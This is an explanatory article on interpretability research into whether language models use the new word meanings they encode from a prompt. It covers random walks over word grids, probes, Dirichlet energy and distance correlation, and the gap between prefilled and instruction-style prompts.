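# Whether language models act on new definitions that they encode from context

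## What does it mean to represent a definition without using it?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns many word meanings during training, but a user can also supply a new meaning in the prompt, either for a name that did not exist at training time or for a familiar word used in a new role. Since 2025, several research groups have looked inside models for traces of these new meanings. They often find them, but the same models often answer as if the new meaning were absent.

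Suppose an experimenter places sixteen common, unrelated words (apple, bird, sand, math and so on) at random on a 4-by-4 grid. The model never sees the grid. Its prompt contains only a random walk over it, a long list of words in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave such walks to the model Llama-3.1-8B and, after enough words, could recover the grid from the model's internal activity. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same in four other models, then asked them to name the word two steps down from a given word. Although the 4-by-4 grid could be recovered from the models' internal activity, they answered correctly only about 40% of the time.

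### Tokens, hidden states, probes and interventions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lepori and colleagues chose words that are each a single token for their experiments. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers and revises it in a series of processing steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on three Qwen3 models, whose hidden states contain 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the hidden states of two words can be near each other or far apart.

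Attention heads, which are components within a layer, move information between tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current hidden state. Without attention heads, the hidden state for "apple" could not reflect the words around it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each one is to come next. This is called next-token prediction, and a model writes a whole answer by repeating it. The weights learned in training do not change during this process. When examples or descriptions in the prompt still change what the model does, researchers call this in-context learning. An in-context representation is a hidden-state pattern that reflects a meaning found only in the prompt.

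To find such patterns, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from hidden states. Probes are usually linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a linear probe as ŷ = g(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. In the grid case, ŷ might be a word's row and column. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable. An intervention instead changes the model's own computation. The experimenter overwrites or deletes part of a hidden state, or switches off a component such as an attention head, and checks whether the output changes.

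### Definition by statement and definition by use

A prompt can state a definition explicitly. Park and colleagues give the example of telling a model that a company has announced a new product called strawberry, after which the word should no longer mean the fruit. A prompt can also leave the definition unstated and use a word consistently in a new way, as the random walk does. The position of "apple" in the second row, for example, is never stated but follows from many observations of which words appear next to each other and which never do. Even then, the walk determines only which words are neighbours. Matsutani and colleagues note that rotating or reflecting the grid changes the meaning of "right", so they convey the rule "two steps to the right" through pairs of words instead of an instruction.

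Park and colleagues appeal to conceptual role semantics to explain why facts about a word's neighbours count as a meaning. On this view, as Block (1997) summarises it in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, the meaning of a representation is the role it plays in an agent's perception, thought and decision-making. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "vixen". To have the concept is to be prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". Block's own example is Newtonian mechanics, in which "force", "mass" and "momentum" can be defined only in terms of one another, and students learn them by using them to solve problems. The words on the grid resemble these terms because each word's position consists in its relations to the others.

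The view has critics, and its defenders disagree about which of a word's uses make up its meaning. In the case of the grid, they could disagree about whether the new meaning of "apple" consists only in which words may follow it or also in what lies two steps away. A model that names valid neighbours but fails at everything further has acquired at most part of the role. If meaning is role, then a pattern in the hidden states that mirrors the grid perfectly but affects nothing the model does is not yet a meaning. Block, however, counts counterfactual uses as part of the role, meaning the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances. A pattern that has no effect in one prompt could therefore still count as a meaning if it would guide the answer to another.

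### Why decodable does not imply used

A probe is a separate model that an experimenter trains to extract information from a network's hidden states. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that any later part of the network uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) illustrate this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* with a hypothetical network whose internal state consists of two blocks of numbers. If the later layers compute the output from the second block alone, a map of the world in the first block would be fully decodable but have no effect on the output. They consider this a practical danger as well, because in a space with very many dimensions even a linear probe can pick out some simple fact that the network never uses.

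Experiments show that probes can recover information that a network hardly needs for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a synthetic task in which one property varied randomly and was irrelevant to what the network had to do, yet a probe recovered it considerably above chance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clearer example, using small models trained on nested brackets. Probes recovered the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the identity of the most recent unclosed bracket. Deleting depth and distance from the hidden states had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse.

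The information in these two studies was either irrelevant or a general feature of the task. Information that a model must infer from the prompt is a closer parallel to the grid, and the results for it are mixed. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a random process with unobserved states generated the prompt, and good prediction required a running estimate of the current state. Intervening on this estimate steered the output of one model. In another, OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the estimate with high accuracy, but even replacing the full hidden state failed to steer the answer. Decoding information from a model therefore doesn't show whether the model uses it.

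A probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model's hidden state when the model itself answers wrongly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate, a linear probe of the last layer identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. This doesn't establish that the model lost the answer between the hidden state and the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the counterexample of a hypothetical model that always gives its highest score to the same candidate, while the score of a second candidate tracks the truth exactly. A probe of the hidden state would be right on every error, but so would a probe of the scores. The scores still contain the information needed to identify the right answer, and the model errs because of how they rank the candidates.

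A hidden state can also affect a model's output when probes fail to decode it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. Replacing the objects' hidden states in the middle layers flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those layers. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing the objects' hidden states there did not change the prediction.

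### Deployable, inert and flexibly deployable

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record from brains. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) imagine two neurons that respond identically to visual motion, one of which has no axon, the fibre that passes signals on to other cells. A researcher who records from both will find the same information in each, but the neuron without an axon can represent motion only for the researcher, because nothing in the animal receives its signal. deCharms and Zador conclude that a representation needs both content, the information it carries, and function, the effect it has on thought or behaviour. To establish function, they recommend looking for correlations with behaviour and, above all, disturbing the signal, which is the only way to distinguish two neurons with identical signals.

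Their other example is a neuron with finely tuned responses to complex sounds. While the animal sleeps, the neuron's signal serves only to trigger a startle at any loud noise, so they argue that it then represents only a loud noise. The neuron's responses are as finely tuned as before, but what they represent depends on the situation.

Lepori and colleagues cite this work and apply the idea to language models. They call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise it is *inert* in that context, even if a probe can decode it. A representation is *flexibly deployable* if it is deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. If a model uses the grid pattern only to continue the walk that gave rise to it, the pattern is deployable. If the model also uses the pattern to answer a question about two steps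 down, the pattern is flexibly deployable.

Here, "deployable" describes what a representation does in a given context, not what it could do under better conditions, so a representation that is inert in one prompt may still be used in another. The definitions also depend on a representation's causal role, which accuracy does not measure directly. For example, a model might use the grid and still answer wrongly because it misread the rule. Wrong answers are therefore evidence of inertness, but establishing it requires an intervention.

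### The two-part test for a world model

Li and colleagues reach a similar distinction from the debate over "world models", a term that researchers have used loosely for any internal picture of the process behind the data. In their formal version, a world *w* produces an input through an observation function α, and the network turns the input into an internal state through a function *f*₁. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, satisfies

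*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ₁(*w*),

where φ₁(*w*) is a simple description of the world. For the grid, *w* is the arrangement of the sixteen words, α(*w*) is the walk, *f*₁(α(*w*)) is the set of hidden states, and φ₁(*w*) lists each word's coordinates. The equation requires the probe to return the right coordinates, in practice to a good approximation.

The causal condition concerns the rest of the computation. Let *f*₂ turn the internal state *z* into the output, and let *h* pick out the aspect of the output that matters, here the word that the model names. The world model is causal if there is a function φ₂ such that

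*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)).

The coordinates that the probe reads are enough to determine the answer. Li and colleagues illustrate the causal test with a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

Li and colleagues require only the first equation for a world model and treat causality as a further condition. Matsutani and colleagues, who follow them, define a world model by both conditions, so one must be able to recover the property from the model's internal representations, and those representations must contribute causally to its predictions. Lepori and colleagues likewise deny that an inert representation is an in-context world model. The stricter usage suits the grid case better, because under the looser one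 a model would count as having a world model of the grid even if the grid never affected an answer.

Li and colleagues also count a world model as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input. Tables of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of many facts about the world, and a random walk is little more than a record of which words are neighbours. Recovering the grid from hidden states may therefore be weaker evidence of sophisticated processing than it seems.

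An experiment on a new definition has to separate three outcomes. The model may not encode the definition, in which case a suitable probe finds no grid. It may encode the definition without using it, in which case the probe finds the grid, but deleting the pattern the probe found doesn't change the answers. Or it may encode the definition and use it, in which case deleting the pattern harms the answers more than deleting an unrelated pattern of the same size. We can't tell these outcomes apart from the answers alone, even when they are correct. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table can predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. Similarly, a language model can name a valid neighbour of "apple" by copying a word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk.

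## How can one tell that a model has taken in a new definition?

If a model has encoded the new meanings that the grid gives to its words, words that are close on the grid should also have hidden states that are close. Researchers can check this by comparing distances directly, without training a probe that might learn the answer by itself. Their findings still depend on which hidden states they choose to average and which dimensions they choose to display.

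### The graph tracing task

Park and colleagues call their task in-context graph tracing. A graph is a set of points, here words, some of which are linked. Linked words are neighbours, and the pattern of links is the graph's topology. The model reads a sequence of words that follows the links and has to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. The main experiments used a 4-by-4 square grid, a ring of ten words and a honeycomb lattice of 30 words.

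The sixteen words on the grid were apple, bird, car, egg, house, milk, plane, opera, box, sand, sun, mango, rock, math, code and phone. A walk might begin "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera". Two words can follow a corner word, and four can follow a central word. For the ring, Park and colleagues used ten fruits and vegetables in an arbitrary order. They replaced the walk with random pairs of neighbours, such as "apple, banana" followed by "orange, onion", so only the two words within a pair had to be neighbours.

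They chose familiar words because each already has a meaning from training, which the prompt has to override. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion learned weights. Four other models gave similar results: the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

They scored each prediction by adding up the probability the model gave to all valid next words. Suppose that "car" lies between "apple" and "bird" on a line. A model that has just read "car" and gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 and "bird" 0.3 scores 0.8. A model that gives "apple" a probability of 1 scores 1, so a full score doesn't require predicting every neighbour. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies the same score to 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 grids, with 200 random assignments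 of words.

### Recovering the grid from hidden states

To look for the grid inside the model, Park and colleagues took the hidden states at one layer for the most recent 50 tokens and averaged those for each word. Because a window of 50 tokens may miss some words, they ran one prompt starting from each word and pooled the hidden states. For the 4-by-4 grid, this produced sixteen averages, each a list of 4,096 numbers.

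Park and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the 4,096-dimensional averages in two dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the averages differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. These two directions are the axes of the plot. In the plots for layer 26 of the model's 32, made after 200, 400 and 1,400 words of context, the sixteen averages gradually form a recognisable grid.

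In the ring experiment, the familiar meanings were still visible in the early layers. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" lay fairly close together, as one would expect of two fruits. Around layer 26, they were on almost opposite sides of the picture, matching their places on the ring. The contrast was greater with more context. When the words already had a strong order, as weekdays do, the new arrangement appeared only in the third and fourth directions.

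The recovered grid was also uneven, with wider spacing in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each word. A long walk on a 4-by-4 grid visits each central word once every 12 steps on average and each corner word once every 24, because visits are proportional to the number of neighbours.

They also point to similar findings in people from earlier neuroscience experiments. Volunteers saw sequences of images that followed a hidden graph, and brain scans showed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal–entorhinal region, which is involved in memory and navigation.

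### Dirichlet energy and distance correlation

A picture that looks like a grid is not a measurement. Park and colleagues therefore computed the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words. Raw energy has an obvious flaw, since it falls to zero if all the words have the same hidden state. They repeated the analysis with states rescaled to a fixed spread, which rules this out, and found similar but noisier results. Lepori and colleagues divide by the sum over all pairs of words:

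*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the averaged hidden state of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Lower values mean that neighbours lie closer together than other pairs do. Shrinking all the distances equally does not change the result.

Their second measure, distance correlation, takes every pair of words into account:

*D* = Corr(‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖₂, ‖*G*ᵢ − *G*ⱼ‖₁)

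The first term is the straight-line distance between two hidden states. The second is the number of steps between the two words in the topology, where *G*ᵢ stands for the coordinates of word *i*. A correlation of 1 means each extra step between two words adds the same amount to the distance between their hidden states.

To illustrate the two measures, suppose that four words stand on a line and each hidden state is a single number. If the states along the line are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three pairs of neighbours each have a squared distance of 1, for a total of 3. The other three pairs add 4, 4 and 9, so the total over all pairs is 20 and the energy is 3/20. If the states are 0, 3, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. The total over all pairs is still 20, so the energy rises to 14/20.

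| Hidden states of the four words | Energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 1, 2 | 0.70 | −0.2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Placing the same four numbers at random gives an average energy of 0.5, because three of the six pairs are neighbours. In the last row of the table, the hidden states separate the left half of the line from the right half but do not encode the order within each half. Both scores are still much better than chance, so an intermediate score can come from a coarse map that would be useless for finding the word two steps away.

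The energy expected by chance also depends on the topology. Of the 120 pairs of words on a 4-by-4 grid, 24 are neighbours, so random placement gives an average energy of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for a line of 25 words. An energy of 0.15 would therefore be better than chance on the grid but worse than chance on the line. Even a perfectly square 4-by-4 grid has a distance correlation of about 0.96, because the measure compares straight-line distances with distances along the grid's rows and columns.

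The energy also helps explain why PCA shows the grid. Park and colleagues proved that if the averaged states minimise the energy without collapsing together, the first two principal components are the graph's spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph on a plane. When they compared the components with the embedding in the real model, the match on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.95 for the grid and 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, but only about 0.75 for the honeycomb.

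However, minimising the energy does not produce an evenly spaced grid. On the four-word line, the lowest possible energy is about 0.146, with states at roughly −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, so the middle gap is wider than the end gaps. The recovered grid was uneven in the same way, so the frequency of visits may not be the only reason for its unevenness. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, also derive a slightly distorted structure from a simplified mathematical model of the network. Their model accounts for the original finding that the energy falls with more context but never reaches zero.

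### Does the map form before the predictions improve?

Park and colleagues plotted energy and accuracy against the length of the context. Energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and the order was the same in all five models. They concluded that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions, and that it can perform the task because it has reorganised its hidden states.

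Park and colleagues describe the change as sudden. Accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster. For Llama-3.1-8B, they place the bend between these two phases at about the 26th example on the 16-word grid and the 13th on the ten-word ring. The bend came later on larger graphs, in a regular relationship with their size. They compare this to percolation, in which adding random links between separate points suddenly joins most of them into one connected cluster, but they call the analogy loose. The bend alone is weak evidence of a sudden change, because their horizontal axis is logarithmic, and a steady rise per word also looks flat and then steep on such an axis.

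A better test is to compare the curve with what simple memorisation would produce. Park and colleagues considered a model that predicts perfectly once it has seen the current word before and otherwise fails. If each of *n* words is equally likely at every position, the chance that a given word has appeared within *l* words is

*p* = 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ.

If a model needs to have seen a word only once, its predicted accuracy on a 25-word grid is 64% after 25 words of context. If it needs to have seen the word twice, the prediction is 26%. Llama's accuracy followed neither predicted curve on a 25-word grid or a 50-word ring, and on honeycomb lattices it was generally lower than both.

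This rules out only a crude kind of memorisation. A model that copies earlier successors with gradually increasing confidence would not follow either curve. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a later post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes both the accuracy and the geometry to this kind of copying.

The claim about timing has another problem. If each example is one word of the walk, the model has seen only 25 steps when accuracy begins to climb on the 16-word grid. The grid has 24 pairs of neighbours, and the shortest walk that covers them all takes 27 steps. The energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy begins to climb, so no single walk can have covered the whole grid by then. The low energy may reflect a partial map, or the pooling of hidden states from sixteen different walks. The order of events could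 also come from a common cause in the model that first changes the hidden states and then, with more context, improves the predictions, without one leading to the other.

### The same effect in other models

The main result has been found in more than one laboratory and more than one family of models. An ICLR Blogposts article reproduced it on Llama-3.1-8B with walks of 1,400 words. Accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words, and PCA again recovered the grid from averages over the last 200 positions.

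Lepori and colleagues ran a broader replication on four models trained to follow instructions: Google's gemma-3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo-2-13b. They used lines of 16 and 25 words and grids of 4 by 4 and 5 by 5, with many random assignments of words to positions. As in the original study, they presented the grids as random walks and the lines as random pairs of neighbours. They averaged hidden states over a sliding window of 50 tokens for the grids and 50 pairs for the lines. In general, energy fell and distance correlation rose as the context grew.

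More exposure to a new definition can leave it less well encoded, which makes it harder to say when a model has learned it. In OLMo-2-13b, the 16-word line appeared quickly in the hidden states but collapsed much later in the same context. Gemma-3-4b was also an exception, behaving less regularly on the 5-by-5 grid, although its distance correlation still rose.

For their later experiments, Lepori and colleagues chose the context length at which each model encoded each topology best, as measured by distance correlation averaged over the last and third-to-last layers. They did this twice, once with the sequence in the model's own reply and once with it in the user's message. The table gives the two lengths in that order.

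| Model | 16-word line | 25-word line | 4-by-4 grid | 5-by-5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 1,200 / 1,150 | 1,350 / 1,600 | 350 / 400 | 650 / 550 |
| gemma-3-12b | 450 / 300 | 500 / 750 | 850 / 650 | 1,550 / 700 |
| gemma-3-4b | 1,300 / 1,600 | 1,500 / 1,550 | 300 / 200 | 100 / 300 |
| OLMo-2-13b | 150 / 1,400 | 200 / 1,350 | 100 / 250 | 800 / 750 |

The best lengths range from 100 to 1,600, with no simple relation to the size of the model or the topology. Moving the sequence from the reply to the user's message changed OLMo's best length for the 16-word line from 150 to 1,400. The figure of 100 for gemma-3-4b on the 5-by-5 grid is surprisingly low. That grid has 40 pairs of neighbours, so a walk of 100 words crosses each link only about two and a half times on average and probably misses a few. These lengths are peaks of a noisy curve and don't mark when a model has finished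 learning. Using them still makes the later tests fairer, because any wrong answers come when the model's hidden states match the topology about as well as they ever do.

### What averages and pictures can hide

Both measures and the PCA pictures rely on averages that the experimenter computes, not the model. At any point in the prompt, the model has a separate hidden state for each occurrence of a word. Averaging these states can remove noise and reveal a pattern present in every occurrence, but it can also create a pattern that no single occurrence has.

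The four-word line shows how. Suppose its words A, B, C and D have hidden states *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of length one and at right angles to the others. All pairs are then equally far apart, and the energy is 0.5, the same as chance. Now suppose the model adds to each hidden state the original state of the preceding word. When B follows C, its state becomes *b* + *c*. A can only follow B, so its state becomes *a* + *b*, and D can only follow C, so its state becomes *c* + *d*. B's state is at squared distance 2 from both, so this occurrence of B is no closer to its neighbour A than to D, which is two steps away.

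B follows A half the time and C half the time, so its average state is *b* + (*a* + *c*)/2. The squared distance from B's average state to A's is 0.5, and to D's is 2.5. Averaging all four words in this way gives an energy of 0.18 and a distance correlation of 0.97, almost as good as those of a perfect line, even though each hidden state records only the current word and the one before it.

ICLR Blogposts made the same point with a 4-by-4 grid. It took sixteen random vectors of 4,096 numbers and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA then showed a clear grid. It also plotted individual hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its state tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word. At least part of the recovered grid therefore reflects which word came immediately before.

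Yang and colleagues, however, prove that under certain assumptions all the hidden states of one word converge on a single point as the context grows, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the position. Each occurrence would then eventually carry the same information as the average. The proof assumes that attention heads spread their weight over the relevant earlier words roughly in proportion to how often those words occur. Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models, but a head that attends only to the previous token does not fit them. Late in a walk of 1,400 words, "math" after "plane" and "math" after "egg" still formed separate clusters, which suggests that convergence was incomplete.

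The size of the window is a smaller concern. A fixed window of 50 tokens includes about four occurrences of a central word per walk and about two of a corner word, so their averages are based on different numbers of occurrences. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a personal blog post by jackransome, instead used the last four occurrences of every word and still recovered the grid. The result is informal, but it suggests that unequal numbers of occurrences do not produce the grid.

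Another method avoids averaging over a word's occurrences. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B random walks on a 6-by-6 grid and treated the hidden states of successive words as points along a path. They measured the angle by which the path turns at each point, and compared the average angle in the first layer with that in later layers. In the middle layers, previously unseen five-word test walks followed a straighter path when they came late in a long context than when they came early. This shows that context changes the individual states, but the measure does not use the structure of the grid. Paths also become straighter for ordinary text, so straightness cannot show that the model has encoded which words are neighbours.

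PCA introduces a different kind of selection, because it keeps only the two directions in which the averages differ most, and the plot alone doesn't show how much was discarded. Researchers also choose the layer and sometimes the components. Park and colleagues show the grids of their additional models at the last layer but the rings at layers 10 to 20, and in Llama-3.2-1B the ring appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two. They had good reason to look there because they knew which ring to expect. Energy and distance correlation use all the dimensions, but they also require the experimenter to supply the correct topology in advance.

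## Does the model use the definition to predict the next word?

A model that has encoded the grid may still not use it. The simplest use would be to name a neighbour of a given word, as every step of the random walk requires. Lepori and colleagues tested this in their first experiment with two prompts, one where the model answers directly after the last word of the walk and one where a few formatting tokens come in between. The models reliably named a valid neighbour with the first prompt but struggled with the second.

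### The same walk in two prompts

Suppose nine words are arranged in a 3-by-3 grid, with lamp, river and coat in the top row, drum, salt and kite in the middle row, and fern, clock and boat in the bottom row. A walk through the grid might be "lamp river salt drum fern clock salt kite", and the next word could be coat, salt or boat.

A chat model reads a conversation as one string of tokens, with special markers showing where each message begins and ends. In the *prefilled condition*, the user's message only asks the model to continue a sequence of words. The experimenter writes the walk into the model's reply, and the model continues as though it had written those words itself. In the *instruction condition*, the user's message contains the walk, and the model answers in a new reply.

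| | Prefilled condition | Instruction condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request before the walk | Continue the sequence of words | Predict the next word, but write an answer marker first |
| Place of the walk | The model's own reply | The user's message |
| End of the walk | … clock salt kite | … clock salt kite |
| Tokens between "kite" and the answer | None | A marker that ends the user's message, a marker that opens the reply, the name of the model's role, and the answer marker |
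| Correct answers | coat, salt, boat | coat, salt, boat |

The prefilled prompt also contains the markers that end one message and open the next, but they come before the walk.

The position of these tokens matters because a model computes its next word from the hidden state of the last token it has read. In the prefilled condition, that token is "kite", and researchers find the grid in the hidden states of words in the walk. In the instruction condition, the last token is the answer marker, which has no place on the grid, so attention heads must first attend to "kite" several tokens back and bring forward the information the answer depends on. Lepori and colleagues designed the comparison to test whether the model can use the new meaning after this delay.

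### Four models on four topologies

Lepori and colleagues ran the experiment on the same four models and four topologies as their replication. They used 1,000 different assignments of words to positions and the context lengths at which distance correlation peaked. They counted any neighbour of the last word as correct. For the line topologies, where the prompt lists pairs of neighbours, this rule makes sense only if the list ends after the first word of a pair.

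A model that picked a word on the topology at random would be right about 12% of the time on the 16-word line, 20% on the 4-by-4 grid, 8% on the 25-word line and 13% on the 5-by-5 grid. An accuracy measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

The models reliably predicted a valid next word in the prefilled condition, as earlier work had found, but struggled in the instruction condition. Lepori and colleagues later call the mismatch between encoding and prediction "a subtle divergence". They show the accuracies in a bar chart and describe them in words, but don't give exact numbers for any model or topology.

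The failure in the instruction condition is surprising because the question is easy to answer even without the grid. The prompt shows many times which words follow the current one, so a model can name a neighbour by copying one of them. A model that fails has neither used the grid nor copied the answer. Because copying is enough, success in the prefilled condition does not show that a model used the grid.

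### Do both prompts produce the same encoding?

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models did worse in the instruction condition because they encoded the topology less well. They computed Dirichlet energy and distance correlation for both prompts, across all models, topologies and context windows, and found that the ratios between the two conditions were close to 1. The small differences they found favoured the instruction condition.

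This result is less surprising given that an attention head can draw only on earlier tokens, so nothing after the walk can change the hidden states of the words in it. The two prompts can affect the encoding only through what comes before the walk, namely the wording of the request and the marker that assigns the walk to the user or to the model. The control shows that these differences have little effect overall, but it doesn't rule out exceptions in individual models. OLMo-2-13b may be one, since its best context length for the 16-word line differed widely between the two prompts.

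Differences in context length do not explain the gap either. The selected context was longer in the instruction condition for nine of the sixteen combinations of model and topology, and longer in the prefilled condition for the other seven.

The control covers only the words inside the walk. The model makes its prediction at the answer marker, and the comparison does not test whether any information about the grid reaches that point. The ratios would be the same if the grid were intact in the walk but absent at the answer marker, or if the model carried the right information forward and then misread the request.

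### Does a longer walk help?

If the grid appears in the hidden states before predictions improve, as Park and colleagues reported, a test at the point where the model encodes the grid best could come too early. Lepori and colleagues repeated the instruction condition with a context of 1,500 words for every model and topology. The original context was shorter than this in thirteen of the sixteen combinations, and was 1,550 or 1,600 words in the other three. For gemma-3-4b on the 4-by-4 grid, the context grew from 200 words to 1,500.

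The extra context did not improve performance. A walk of 1,500 words crosses each of the 24 links on the 4-by-4 grid about 60 times on average, and each of the 40 links on the 5-by-5 grid nearly 40 times. The correct answers had repeatedly appeared next to the word in question, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the errors.

The models struggled in both the original test and the long walk. A longer context does not guarantee a better encoding, and OLMo's encoding of the 16-word line collapsed late. The errors on the long walk could therefore come from a representation that had already decayed. Decay does not explain the errors in the original test, which used the context length at which each representation was at its best.

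### Hu and Frank's argument about task demands

The idea of delaying the prediction came from a study of ordinary sentences. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the concept of a task demand from developmental psychology. A task demand is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it but cannot yet say the word, so a test that required speech would underestimate what they know.

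One of Hu and Frank's experiments is similar to the two conditions here. It used LAMBADA, a collection of short passages whose last word is predictable only from the whole passage. Hu and Frank removed the last word of each passage and recorded the log probability that the model gave to it. In the direct version, the model read only the passage. In the prompted version, it first read a question about which word was most likely to come next, then the passage, and then the label "Prediction:". Both versions require the same knowledge, but in the prompted version the model must also interpret a question and predict the word after a label instead of directly after the passage.

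Hu and Frank tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The direct version generally gave better scores than the prompted version, and the gap was smaller in larger models (*p* = 0.005). They also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of training. Its direct score rose early and levelled off, while its prompted score kept improving. Hu and Frank treat the direct score as the true measure of a model's ability to predict words, and the prompted score as a measure of the same ability under an added demand.

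Their other contrast is between two ways of getting an answer from the model. On analogies between rows of digits, the model either produced the missing digits or had its probabilities compared across a fixed set of options. Models generally scored higher with the fixed options, and the difference again shrank as models grew. On trick questions, where an intuitive answer is wrong, the relation between this difference and model size was not statistically significant.

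This argument also applies to the grid, where it gives a different reading of Experiment 1. Lepori and colleagues infer from the errors that in-context representations are largely inert outside the walk that produced them. On the different reading, the prefilled condition measures what the model can do with the new meanings, and the instruction condition understates this ability because the model handles the request badly.

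### Do the controls rule out the rival reading?

Both controls are as consistent with a problem in how the model handles the request as they are with inertness. If the request is the problem, the model should encode the walk equally well in the two conditions, and it does. A longer walk should not help either, because it does not make the request any clearer. It may even hurt, because the request comes before the walk, so the model has to recall an instruction from 1,500 words earlier.

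The models' training counts against the rival reading. Hu and Frank tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow requests. The models in Experiment 1 were also trained to follow requests, so a plain request for the next word should be easier for them. The request is still unusual for a chat model, since users rarely send a thousand unrelated nouns and ask for one more.

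Model size could provide a further test. If a task demand causes the gap, it should be smaller in the 27-billion-weight gemma-3 than in the 4-billion-weight version. Lepori and colleagues describe the result for all their models together rather than by size. Most of the closed reasoning models they tried did reasonably well at next-word prediction, which fits the expected pattern, but those models also write out intermediate steps before answering.

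The boundary between two messages can lower performance even when the prompt defines nothing new. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) studies passages that models memorised in training. The usual test gives a model the start of a passage and measures whether it continues with the rest. When a chat format put the start in the user's message and the continuation in the model's reply, measured recall fell substantially for every model and every length of opening tested. The weights still held the passage, but the model had learned it as unbroken text, without the marker that the chat format inserts before the continuation. A random walk is also a text in which each word directly follows another, so the same boundary could disrupt its continuation. The parallel is incomplete because the instruction condition includes an explicit request for the next word and a bare chat format does not.

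The scoring method may add another requirement. Suppose that, after the walk ending in "kite", a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "the", 0.2 to "salt", 0.15 each to "coat" and "boat", and 0.1 to "clock". Three reasonable ways to score this prediction give completely different results.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The most likely word of all must be a neighbour | 0 |
| Total probability of all the neighbours | 0.5 |
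| The most likely of the nine grid words must be a neighbour | 1 |

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses the total probability and puts nothing between the walk and the prediction, which keeps both demands low. On a harder task, Matsutani and colleagues take the highest-scoring candidate word. Scoring the word the model generates is stricter, because a badly formed reply counts as an error even if the model ranks the neighbours above every other word on the grid. The accuracies in Experiment 1 do not show whether a model named the wrong grid word or no grid word.

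### Is the delay a distraction or the point of the test?

Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the sums harder, but presenting them as a story adds a task demand, because reading a story is not part of arithmetic. Whether a feature counts as a task demand therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure.

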